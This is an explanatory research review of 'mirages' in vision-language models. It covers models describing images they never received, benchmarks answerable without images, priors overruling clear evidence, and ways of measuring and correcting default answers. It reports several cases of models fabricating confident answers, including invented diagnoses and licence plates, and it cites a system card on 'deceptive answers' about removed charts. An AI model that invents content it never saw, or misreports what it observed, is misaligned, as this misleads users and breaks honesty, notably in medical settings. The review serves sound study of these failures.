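To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that do not exist. The questions are split evenly across 20 categories, including chest X-rays, license plates, floor plans and paintings. GPT-5 judged the answers, and any answer that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average.

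Adding an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", similar to those in many benchmark prompts, raised the rate of such answers to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than when software called them directly. The difference disappeared when the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1". That line was false, so the user had partly misled the model, but software could cause the same mismatch by losing a file after counting it.

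Different models often invented different things in reply to the same question:

| Question | Invented answers |
|---|---|
| Which celestial object is this? | Mars (Gemini 3 Pro), Saturn (GPT-4.1), the Moon (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Which tissue is on this slide? | kidney (GPT-5), heart muscle (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| What language is this newspaper in? | Spanish (Gemini 3 Pro), Chinese (Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning) |

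The celestial objects are all familiar, as expected of guesses from a prior, but the models do not share a single default answer. Some invented answers are not common ones. Gemini 3 Pro read a nonexistent Texas license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. No particular plate number is frequent in text, so the prior probably supplies the general form of a plate and the model fills in the characters somehow.

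A model can also invent the same picture repeatedly. GDELT Project's *The Limitations Of Multimodal Large Language Models* shows seven attempts by an unnamed older model to describe one image from Russian television. Three attempts described an orange and white tabby cat on a windowsill, and one described a wheat field. The other three mentioned a slogan that was in the image, so the model had received the image at least some of the time. If all seven requests were in one conversation, the model may have been repeating its first description of the cat.

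### Why the invented diagnoses lean toward disease

A single answer to a question reveals little about a model's prior, so Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro each of their medical questions 200 times, with a different random seed each time. The questions were about a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide. Each prompt falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis".

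"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but answers naming a disease together clearly outnumbered them. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

This result seems strange for a prior, since healthy scans are common and most moles are harmless. Reporting bias would explain it, because a model learns from what people write and ask about rather than from how often patients are ill. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) point out that images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy, and that people ask about an image because there is something to see in it.

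This selection can make a disease much more common in the training data than it is among patients. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 900 are normal and 100 show a disease. If 1% of the normal scans and half of the diseased ones end up in a published case or an online question, the model learns from 9 normal scans and 50 diseased ones. Its prior for disease is then about 85%, although only 10% of patients have the disease.

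"Normal" could still be the most frequent single answer. If the 85% is spread evenly over ten diseases, each has 8.5%, while "normal" has 15%.

The prompt probably also contributed. A person who asks for a final diagnosis of "my skin mole" usually has a reason to worry, and the word "diagnosis" makes the name of a disease a more likely answer. The lean toward disease is not universal, since GPT-5 described its imaginary chest X-ray as normal. The selection account fits the results, but neither group tested it by changing the share of healthy scans in a model's training data.

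### High scores without the images

Models can answer many benchmark questions without the pictures. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual material. They divided the accuracy without it by the accuracy with it and called the result the mirage score. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images and 61.5% with them, a score of 71%. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the visual material. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

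These percentages need some correction for lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions in this test, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though it had learned nothing from the questions. The prompts also named the benchmark, which in a separate test raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, perhaps because the model had seen the same or similar questions in training.

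The published counts don't entirely fit the paper's claim that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. For that to be true, each model must keep more than half its accuracy without images, but the counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions. The counts may come from a different run.

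The most extreme result came from Asadi and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen test questions, the model outperformed all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-ray findings, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

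The fine-tuning taught the model which answers tend to be right for questions phrased in a certain way. The radiologists had no such practice, so the result doesn't make the model a better diagnostician than they are. It shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be guessed from the questions and answer options alone. It also shows how accurate a prior can be when fitted to one set of questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Many questions would be deleted even if they were all flawless, because when three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 49% of the time.

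The cleaning also removes every question a participating model guessed correctly, so a model that always made the same guesses would score zero on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% on the original MicroVQA to 15.4% on the cleaned version, below the 20% expected from random guesses among five options. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

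### Why being told to guess lowers the score

Asadi and colleagues tested whether mirages are guesses by giving GPT-5.1 three benchmarks without the images. In what they call mirage mode, the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. In guess mode, the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks, whereas it should have been the same in both modes if mirages were guesses. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for five, and tied for two.

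The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* notes that the model has the same information in both modes. Knowing that the image is missing doesn't help anyone choose between the options, so an ideal reader would do equally well in both.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question when told to guess. When it instead behaves as though an image were present, they think it constructs a plausible picture using subtler patterns in how such questions are written. They describe this account as inferential because they did not examine the model's internal workings.

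The wording of the instruction alone may explain the drop. The guess prompt revealed that the image was missing, invited a guess and asked for a reason. If this made GPT-5.1 decline to answer more often, its accuracy would fall even with no change in how it ranked the options.

Instructions can change how readily models answer. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts had strict instructions such as "Only output an integer". Ahmed and colleagues found that telling one model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%. These results are about whether a model answers, not how accurately it answers, so they make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

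Memorization is another explanation, and it doesn't require the model to imagine a picture. If GPT-5.1 had memorized some of the answers, it might retrieve them more easily when a question looks the way it does online, without a notice about a removed image. Ruscio and Thompson's models recalled some facts with one prompt format but not with another.

Counting the refusals in each mode would test the first explanation, and repeating the comparison with newly written questions would test the second. So far the finding comes from one model and one wording of the guess prompt. Whatever the cause, a model's answers without an image depend on how the prompt describes the situation, which makes it harder to estimate the model's prior from them.

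### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) also suspect two mechanisms. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers directly from the question. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there (a "spurious image") and answers from that.

They looked for traces of mirages when the model did receive an image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, they labeled its answer mirage-like. If, without the image, the model responded that it could not answer, they labeled its answer with the image as not mirage-like. They also rephrased each question four times and collected pairs in which a slight change of wording changed the label. They then tested whether probes could predict the label from the model's internal activity.

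On VQA-RAD, simple probes trained on these pairs were right 75% of the time for a model with 2 billion parameters and 72% for one with 32 billion, where chance is 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the answers was right 62% and 59% of the time. Some probes reached 97%, but that figure is less impressive than it looks, because those probes used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, and the labels also came from comparing those two conditions.

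A more basic weakness is that the method can label an answer mirage-like even when the model used the picture. For example, a model that would guess "mountain" without a picture gives the same answer when it correctly reads a picture of a mountain.

To separate the two mechanisms, Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much a question's text raises the log-probability of the right answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For the smaller model, the increase averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The VQA-RAD questions made the right answer less probable, yet the model still produced mirages on them. The researchers take this as a sign of spurious images. But a misleading textual prior would also produce a negative value. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis based on correlations.

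### Mirages as imputation

Ahmed and colleagues offer an account that covers both mechanisms. It starts from how much an image adds to the answer once the question is known:

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

*A* is the answer, *V* is the image and *Q* is the question. *H* is the entropy, which equals the lowest average loss any predictor could reach with the information listed after the bar. The difference is therefore the most a model can lower its loss by looking at the image.

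In the earlier invented example, 57% of the drawings show mountains, 38% houses and 5% tents. A model that ignores the drawings and always predicts these shares has an average loss of 0.84. If every drawing is clear, a model that reads them perfectly has a loss of zero, so reading the drawings lowers the loss by 0.84. If the question is instead "Is there a roof?" and the answer is yes for 95% of the drawings people ask about, a model that ignores the drawings and always gives "yes" a 95% probability has an average loss of only 0.20. Learning to read the drawings then reduces the loss much less.

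Any gain from reading the image still favors a model that reads it. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a small gain gives only a weak push toward using the image, because vision-language models are usually built on language models that already predict many answers well from text. How far this applies depends on the subject, since access to the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across the ten domains they studied.

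The second part of the account concerns missing images. Ordinary training pairs each question with its proper image, so the loss never penalizes what a model does without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by imputation, which means replacing a missing value with a likely one:

*P*(*a* | *q*, no image) = Σ *P*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *P*(*v* | *q*)

The sum runs over possible images *v*, each weighted by how likely it is to accompany the question *q*. The paper approximates the sum using only the most likely image.

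For the drawings, the full sum equals the prior, with "mountain" at 57%. Under the approximation, once the model has settled on an imaginary mountain, "mountain" has a probability near 100%, and details such as slopes and snow follow from that image. That would explain why mirages are so detailed and confident. But the sum and the approximation agree only when one image is much more likely than the rest. The equation is also an assumption about what models do, and the researchers did not derive it from training.

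### Blank and mismatched images

A user can also supply a black rectangle or the wrong file. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 inputs from ten domains. They paired each question with its own image, a wrong image of the same kind, an image from another domain or a black image. They report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%.

These rates understate the problem because their denominator includes valid inputs. Only three quarters of the inputs were invalid, so the maximum rate is 75.0%. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of invalid inputs that a model answered without expressing uncertainty. That share was 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 (the lowest of the 14 models), 97% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for three smaller models.

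However, the judge received only the text of the answer, so it could count a model's accurate description of the wrong image it had been given as a mirage. With a judge that also knew what each image showed, Ahmed and colleagues measured mirage rates of 45% to 88% for ten models on similar inputs, compared with 70% to 98% for a text-only judge.

Capable models often rejected invalid inputs when the prompt told them to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 15% of the invalid inputs and GPT-5.4 accepted 24%. The weakest model, BLIP2, still accepted all of them.

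Miah and colleagues also built a detector that uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, instead of relying on the model's own judgment. It compares the question with small regions of the image and withholds the answer if they match poorly. Used alone, it let through 10% of the invalid inputs and sorted 83.5% of all inputs correctly. But it was no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another patient's.

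Checking whether a model repeats its answer worked poorly. A measure of agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. This makes sense because a model can give the same default answer every time. If the image is missing altogether, no detector is needed because the software can check whether a file is attached.

### Training models to decline

Developers can also supply the examples that ordinary training lacks. For GPT-5, OpenAI removed images and other content from requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning version of GPT-5 then gave deceptive answers to 9% of chart questions whose images had been removed, compared with 87% for the earlier o3.

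That is far below the rate of over 60% on Phantom-0. The two tests used different questions, settings and definitions of failure, and OpenAI's test closely resembled the training. A model that learns to notice a missing chart may therefore still fail to notice some other missing images.

Ahmed and colleagues developed TIDE, a two-stage training method. The first stage trains the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image among five candidates. In the second, the model gets each question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image from another domain. It learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline in the other three cases.

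The method reduced mirages in all ten models tested, from 45–88% of invalid inputs to 3–18%. The table gives the averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Input and error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, model answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another domain, model answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind, model answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
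| Right image, model declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the method's drawback, which varied a lot. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 3%, but the model declined 44% of the valid questions. The judge tended to count more mirages than human raters did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

In further tests, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with their proper images raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%, perhaps because such training teaches a model that the image is always there. Adding black images to the training data stopped mirages on black images, but the rate on wrong images was still 92%. Adding unanswerable questions about valid images, with refusals as the correct answers, left the overall rate at 77%. The model had to be trained to decline on more than one kind of invalid image.

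The experiments gave less support to the theory behind the first stage. Ahmed and colleagues proved that a certain training objective rules out models that ignore the image, but when they trained a model with that objective, mirages stayed about as common as before. TIDE uses a different objective for its first stage, and that stage alone made mirages more common. Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples of declining to answer.

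The training also affected how the model handled images that were hard to read. When the researchers blurred valid images, refusals by a version trained only with the second stage rose from 22% to 75%, although none of the three kinds of invalid image in its training was blurred. Some of those refusals may have been unnecessary, because a blurred image can still contain enough detail to answer the question.

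## When expectation overrules clear evidence

A prior can also produce a wrong answer when the input is complete and easy to read. For example, a model might answer "mountain" when shown a sharp photograph of a tent with an open door flap. If the photograph had failed to arrive, that guess would have been right as often as such photographs show mountains. But no mountain looks like the tent in the photograph, so the likelihood for "mountain" is zero, and its posterior probability is zero whatever the prior.

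Evidence is rarely that decisive, and a strong prior should sometimes outweigh it. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, and a hurried viewer counts five legs on a normal dog 2% of the time. When this viewer counts five, the odds are still about 200 to 1 that the dog has four. "Four" is then the better guess, but the viewer could also look again, and careful counting gives the right answer for both kinds of photograph. A wrong answer about a clear picture is therefore an error whatever the base rate. That leaves open whether the model misread the picture or read it correctly and still answered from expectation.

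### A likely sentence in place of the right one

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, however improbable it is as English. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"), but only 13% when it was an improbable one ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?").

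One of the messages, coded with a shift of 13, should have come out as "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by one letter in code as well:

| Word | Coded with a shift of 13 |
|---|---|
| chanted | punagrq |
| changed | punatrq |

The message contained "punagrq". Its fifth letter, G, is the 7th in the alphabet, and moving it forward 13 places gives the 20th, T. The decoded word therefore cannot be "changed", whose fifth letter is G.

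McCoy and colleagues explain the error with Bayes' rule. A perfect decoder would give "changed" a likelihood of zero, but a language model's estimate is noisier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "changed" is 1,000 times as probable as "chanted" in this sentence, and that the model estimates a 95% chance of seeing "punagrq" if the word is "chanted" and a 1% chance if it is "changed". The evidence favors "chanted" by 95 to 1, but "changed" is still more than 10 times as probable overall. The model would get the word right only if its 1% estimate fell below about 0.1%.

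When researchers put one unexpected word into an otherwise ordinary sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the expected sentence more often than the correct one.

GPT-4 also filled gaps in this test. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, but under 3% of those with any other shift. For a message about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". That answer was unrelated to the message, whereas "changed" had only one wrong letter.

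Ciphers are hard for language models, so even "changed" may reflect trouble decoding the cipher more than disregard for clear evidence. Reversing a list of words is a fairer test because every word of the answer is already in the prompt. GPT-4 still scored 97% when the reversed list made a probable sentence and 53% when it didn't. Models were also unusually accurate at counting the words in a list when the total was a multiple of ten, but a correct "30", like a correct "mountain", may only be a frequent guess.

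Reasoning before answering reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones. It handled rare versions of a task much better than earlier models had. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but again used far more tokens than for the usual first-letter kind. A model that can run code can avoid the effect more easily, because a decoding program's output doesn't depend on how likely the sentence is.

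### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Pictures make it easier for people to check that the evidence is clear. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, or by removing a piece from a chessboard. They then asked five vision-language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) to count the legs, stripes or pieces. All five correctly answered every question about the unaltered pictures.

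| Pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Altered logos | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) boards with one piece changed | 26.3% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.4% |
| Average of the seven | 17.1% |

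The illusions raise the average because those questions had yes-or-no answers and half the pictures were originals. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%. The expected answer made up 75.7% of all answers across the seven categories and 94% of the wrong answers about animals.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models have learned the usual numbers, but not that they can count. A model that has memorized that a Go board has 19 lines each way can answer without using the picture. On an altered board, the same model might answer "19" because it can't count that many thin lines, which would be guessing rather than overruling clear evidence. The animal pictures are a better test of overruling, since people count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

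In the patterned grids, the number of dots or strokes in each cell follows a simple rule, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern, which accounted for 56% of their wrong answers. Vo and colleagues drew these grids from scratch, so the expectation came from the surrounding cells rather than from the models' memory.

Among newer models, Grok-4 did no better, averaging 18%, and GPT-5 did somewhat better, averaging 31%. Most of GPT-5's gain came from the chess pieces, where it got 85% right. It counted the legs correctly in only 5% of the animal pictures.

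### Information that is present but unused

Vo and colleagues investigated whether models fail to detect the extra leg or detect it but don't use it in their answers. They examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model whose language part has half a billion parameters. Using thousands of pictures, they trained probes on the model's internal activity to distinguish four-legged animals from five-legged ones. For comparison, they also trained probes on pictures of four or five plain rectangles, where neither number is more expected.

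| What gave the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95% | 99% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91% | 98% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89% | 100% |
| The model itself | 50% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50%. The information about the fifth leg therefore fades only slightly as it passes through the network, and the probes can still detect it in the last layer. The model fails at the final step, when it has to turn its internal activity into an answer. It answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

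Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected. But the model also got only 66% of the rectangles right, although the probes identified the number almost perfectly and no strong expectation interfered. Some of the failure is therefore ordinary difficulty in using visual information to count. A probe also has an easier task than the model because it was trained to detect one specific difference. It may even have picked up traces of the editing that added the fifth leg.

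### Newer models and stricter tests

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces 554 pairs of pictures designed to help distinguish errors caused by expectation from errors caused by poor counting. Each pair has a normal picture and an altered one, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Most of the counts are small. The study tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions with four options each.

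| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | 64.6% |

When the models answered wrongly, they chose the usual number 77% of the time. If they had simply miscounted, their errors should have spread over the three wrong options, with about a third landing on the usual number. The researchers switched reasoning off for this comparison, so it doesn't show the models' best performance.

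Models gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%). Relying on expectation is a little more defensible when a leg seems to be missing, because it might be hidden behind another one, but the researchers had checked that the altered parts were fully visible.

The picture itself seems to trigger the expectation. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to count, which made the animal harder to recognize, raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

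How often models answer from expectation instead of the evidence also depends on the subject. According to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong answer for 84.5% of altered counting pictures, 66.3% of altered medical ones and 14.5% of altered industrial ones.

Charts provide perhaps the clearest case of expectation overruling evidence that a model has. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) secretly reversed the prices in a well-known diamond dataset, so that larger stones cost less. They then had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plot the data and describe the result. No model ever reported the downward trend, and all of them described the expected upward one. To test whether the models could read plots at all, Altman and Couch also gave them data with neutral names such as "x" and "y", and the models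 got 85% to 100% right.

In a further test with the altered data, a second copy of the model described the plot while ignoring the axis labels, and the first copy received this description in words. The descriptions were fairly accurate, yet the first copy usually doubted or ignored them, which poor vision can't explain. Some doubt was reasonable, because the dataset is famous and nobody had mentioned changing it. But the models reported a trend that wasn't in the plot, whereas a careful analyst would have reported the downward trend and asked whether something was wrong with the data.

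### Image quality and prior as a weighted sum

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tried to predict when a model would answer from a picture rather than from expectation. They gave eleven open models a statement to complete alongside strange images, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They counted an image only if the model preferred the expected answer when it saw no picture. With the clear picture, the models chose the answer it supported 64% to 82% of the time, so expectation overruled clear evidence in the other 18% to 36% of cases.

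The researchers then added blur or noise and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* log τ − *bs* + *c*

*P* is the probability that the model's answer follows the picture rather than the expectation, so the left side is the log odds. Image clarity, τ, is 1 for a clean picture and falls as the damage grows. For blur of strength σ, it equals 1/(1 + σ²). Prior strength, *s*, is the expected answer's lead in logits when there is no picture, minus the average lead over all the images. The weights *a* and *b* show how much clarity and prior strength affect the model's answer, and *c* is the intercept.

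| Model | Picture wins when clear | Clarity weight *a* | Prior weight *b* | Variation explained in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.4% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 9.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 73.6% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 6.2% |
| Emu3-Chat | 64.1% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 74.5% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 2.9% |

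For a picture that LLaVA-1.5 follows 73% of the time when it is clear, blur with σ = 3 lowers τ to 0.1. This reduces the log odds by 0.71, so the model follows the picture about 57% of the time. If the prior is also 2 logits stronger than average, the log odds fall by another 0.44, and the rate drops to about 46%.

This sum works roughly like Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale, as does the split of a logit into a baseline and an item-specific part. It isn't exactly Bayes' rule, because τ measures the quality of the whole picture rather than the likelihood of a particular answer. Clarity and prior strength seem to act separately. In most fits, an interaction term stayed within a small limit set in advance, and it didn't improve predictions. The researchers didn't test whether the weights are optimal.

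The equation predicts individual choices poorly. On images held back from the fitting, it explained 3% to 10% of the variation, measured as deviance (which is based on logarithmic loss). Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. For LLaVA-NeXT, adding clarity to the prior barely improved the predictions. For Gemma-3, the estimate of the prior's weight was too uncertain to rule out zero.

One likely reason for the poor fit is that a single measure of clarity doesn't account for where the evidence is in the picture. Turning the unexpected object gray, such as the eagle, usually moved the model toward the expected answer, while turning an equal area elsewhere gray had very little effect. Shrinking the object to half its size also weakened the picture's influence on the answer.

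Much of what the equation describes is sensible, because a model should rely more on the prior when a picture is blurred. The errors on clear pictures are more puzzling. Vankadaru and DuTell predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would reduce these errors, but it didn't for any of the nine models they tested. Restoring the object in a badly blurred picture did help, by 10 to 35 points.

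In a short test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, clearer pictures also prevailed over expectation more often. But the researchers had to use the open models' values for the prior, so the test gives weaker evidence of how strongly these newer models' own expectations influence their answers.

### A familiar association against a decisive condition

The same conflict can arise in plain text. Someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be there. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

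They also wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, plus one fact that rules one of them out. Their illustration describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Einstein and Fermi as the choices. A model that links relativity with Einstein and misses the "not" will wrongly choose Einstein. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%.

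Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts separately. When GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the wrong scientist, it still answered both of these follow-up questions correctly 53% of the time. Missing knowledge still mattered, since the model chose wrongly 37% of the time when it missed at least one follow-up, compared with 6% when it got both right.

The proposed explanation is that an association seen often in training overrides the rarer one the question requires. In the mathematical version, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how much more often its association occurred in training. This result assumes that the prompt's details don't change which of the two answers looks more plausible. That nearly assumes what needs explaining, which is why the model doesn't follow those details, and Hu and colleagues say the assumption holds only in some situations.

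They didn't measure the frequencies either, because the training data are not public. They did check whether the models tend to choose the more famous person, and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 chose wrongly 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Perhaps models have learned enough about famous people to rule them out. If frequency explains the errors, it must be the frequency of particular pairings, such as a person with a prize. The training experiment with the fictional Ada and Ben showed that such pairings can create a preference, but nobody has shown that they caused these errors.

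### One phenomenon or several?

All of these errors can be described as a model combining an expectation with evidence and giving the evidence too little weight. Some evidence also suggests a shared mechanism, at least within vision-language models. In the models that Vankadaru and DuTell examined, visual evidence took much the same route to the position where the answer forms whether or not the picture contradicted the prior, arriving 53% to 74% of the way through the network. Overruling the evidence therefore doesn't seem to need a special process that switches on when there is a conflict.

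Boosting 20 of the components that carry this evidence corrected 12% to 33% of the cases where expectation had overruled it. On a second set of images, the same change often did no better than boosting random components, and it turned too many right answers into wrong ones.

The description covers several kinds of error, though, and remedies that work for one do little for another. More reasoning cut Claude's errors on the scientist questions from 23.9% to 6.2%, but in the four models tested on CounterCount's altered pictures, it raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. Warning models that the pictures might be altered added 4.3 points. For the diamond prices, neither extra reasoning nor instructions to describe only the visible pattern had any effect. The same instructions raised accuracy to 92% on invented data about familiar subjects, such as hours of study and test scores. A general expectation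 about studying seems easier to correct than the memory of a specific dataset.

Two models can give the same wrong answer to the same picture for different reasons. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini labeled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, though some of that gain may have come from guessing "five", since one of the examples had five legs and so did three quarters of the test animals. o4-mini gave the usual number in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but only 8% of its answers were correct. Nearly four in five were other wrong numbers, so o4-mini had trouble counting the legs even when it didn't give the usual number.

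## Measuring a model's default answers and correcting for them

If a model relies too heavily on its prior, researchers can measure the prior and remove it from the answers' scores. They can't read the prior directly, so they estimate it from the model's output. They can replace the input with filler, average over many real inputs, or use each answer to generate the next input. These methods can give different results for the same model. Removing the prior is also risky because it often contains useful knowledge.

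### Replacing the input with filler

A tester can measure a model's default answer by keeping the question and replacing the informative part of the input with filler. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt with two labeled film reviews, one negative and one positive, and put "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, rather than the 50% one might expect when there is no review to judge.

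Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that label received when the input was filler. Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing by the filler probabilities, 61.8% and 38.2%, gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the predicted label changes from "Positive" to "Negative". "Calibration" here means correcting for the model's default preference among labels, not matching its confidence to its accuracy.

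This requires access to the model's probabilities. If a service returns only text, a tester can ask the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and count the answers. With 200 requests, a share of 57% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

The filler estimate combines several biases. GPT-3 favored labels that were frequent among the prompt's examples, came last among them, or were common in text generally. In one test with 14 equally common topics and no examples, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often GPT-3 chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with the label's frequency on the web, so frequency accounted for a little under half of the variation. Contextual calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy depend less on the choice of examples.

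The method assumes that the filler carries no information and that all labels should be equally probable when it is the input. However, "N/A" often does carry information. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting with "N/A" biased GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, toward labeling reviews positive.

The problem is worse when a task compares two texts. In an entailment task, the model decides whether one text supports another. If both texts are "N/A", the model leans toward "entailment" because they match perfectly. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason filler estimates fail on such tasks. Dividing by too high an estimate for "entailment" should push the corrected answers away from it, yet they report that the corrected answers from Google's PaLM 2 leaned toward it. The filler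 estimate was clearly poor, but the matching texts don't fully explain the result.

Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with random words from the texts to be classified. Their method, domain-context calibration, strings together as many words as an average text contains and averages the model's probabilities over 20 such strings. For a collection of tweets in which hateful and neutral ones were nearly equally common, random English words gave GPT-J no preference. With random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" 95%. On three collections of tweets, GPT-3's average score was 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with random words from the tweets. (The score is macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.)

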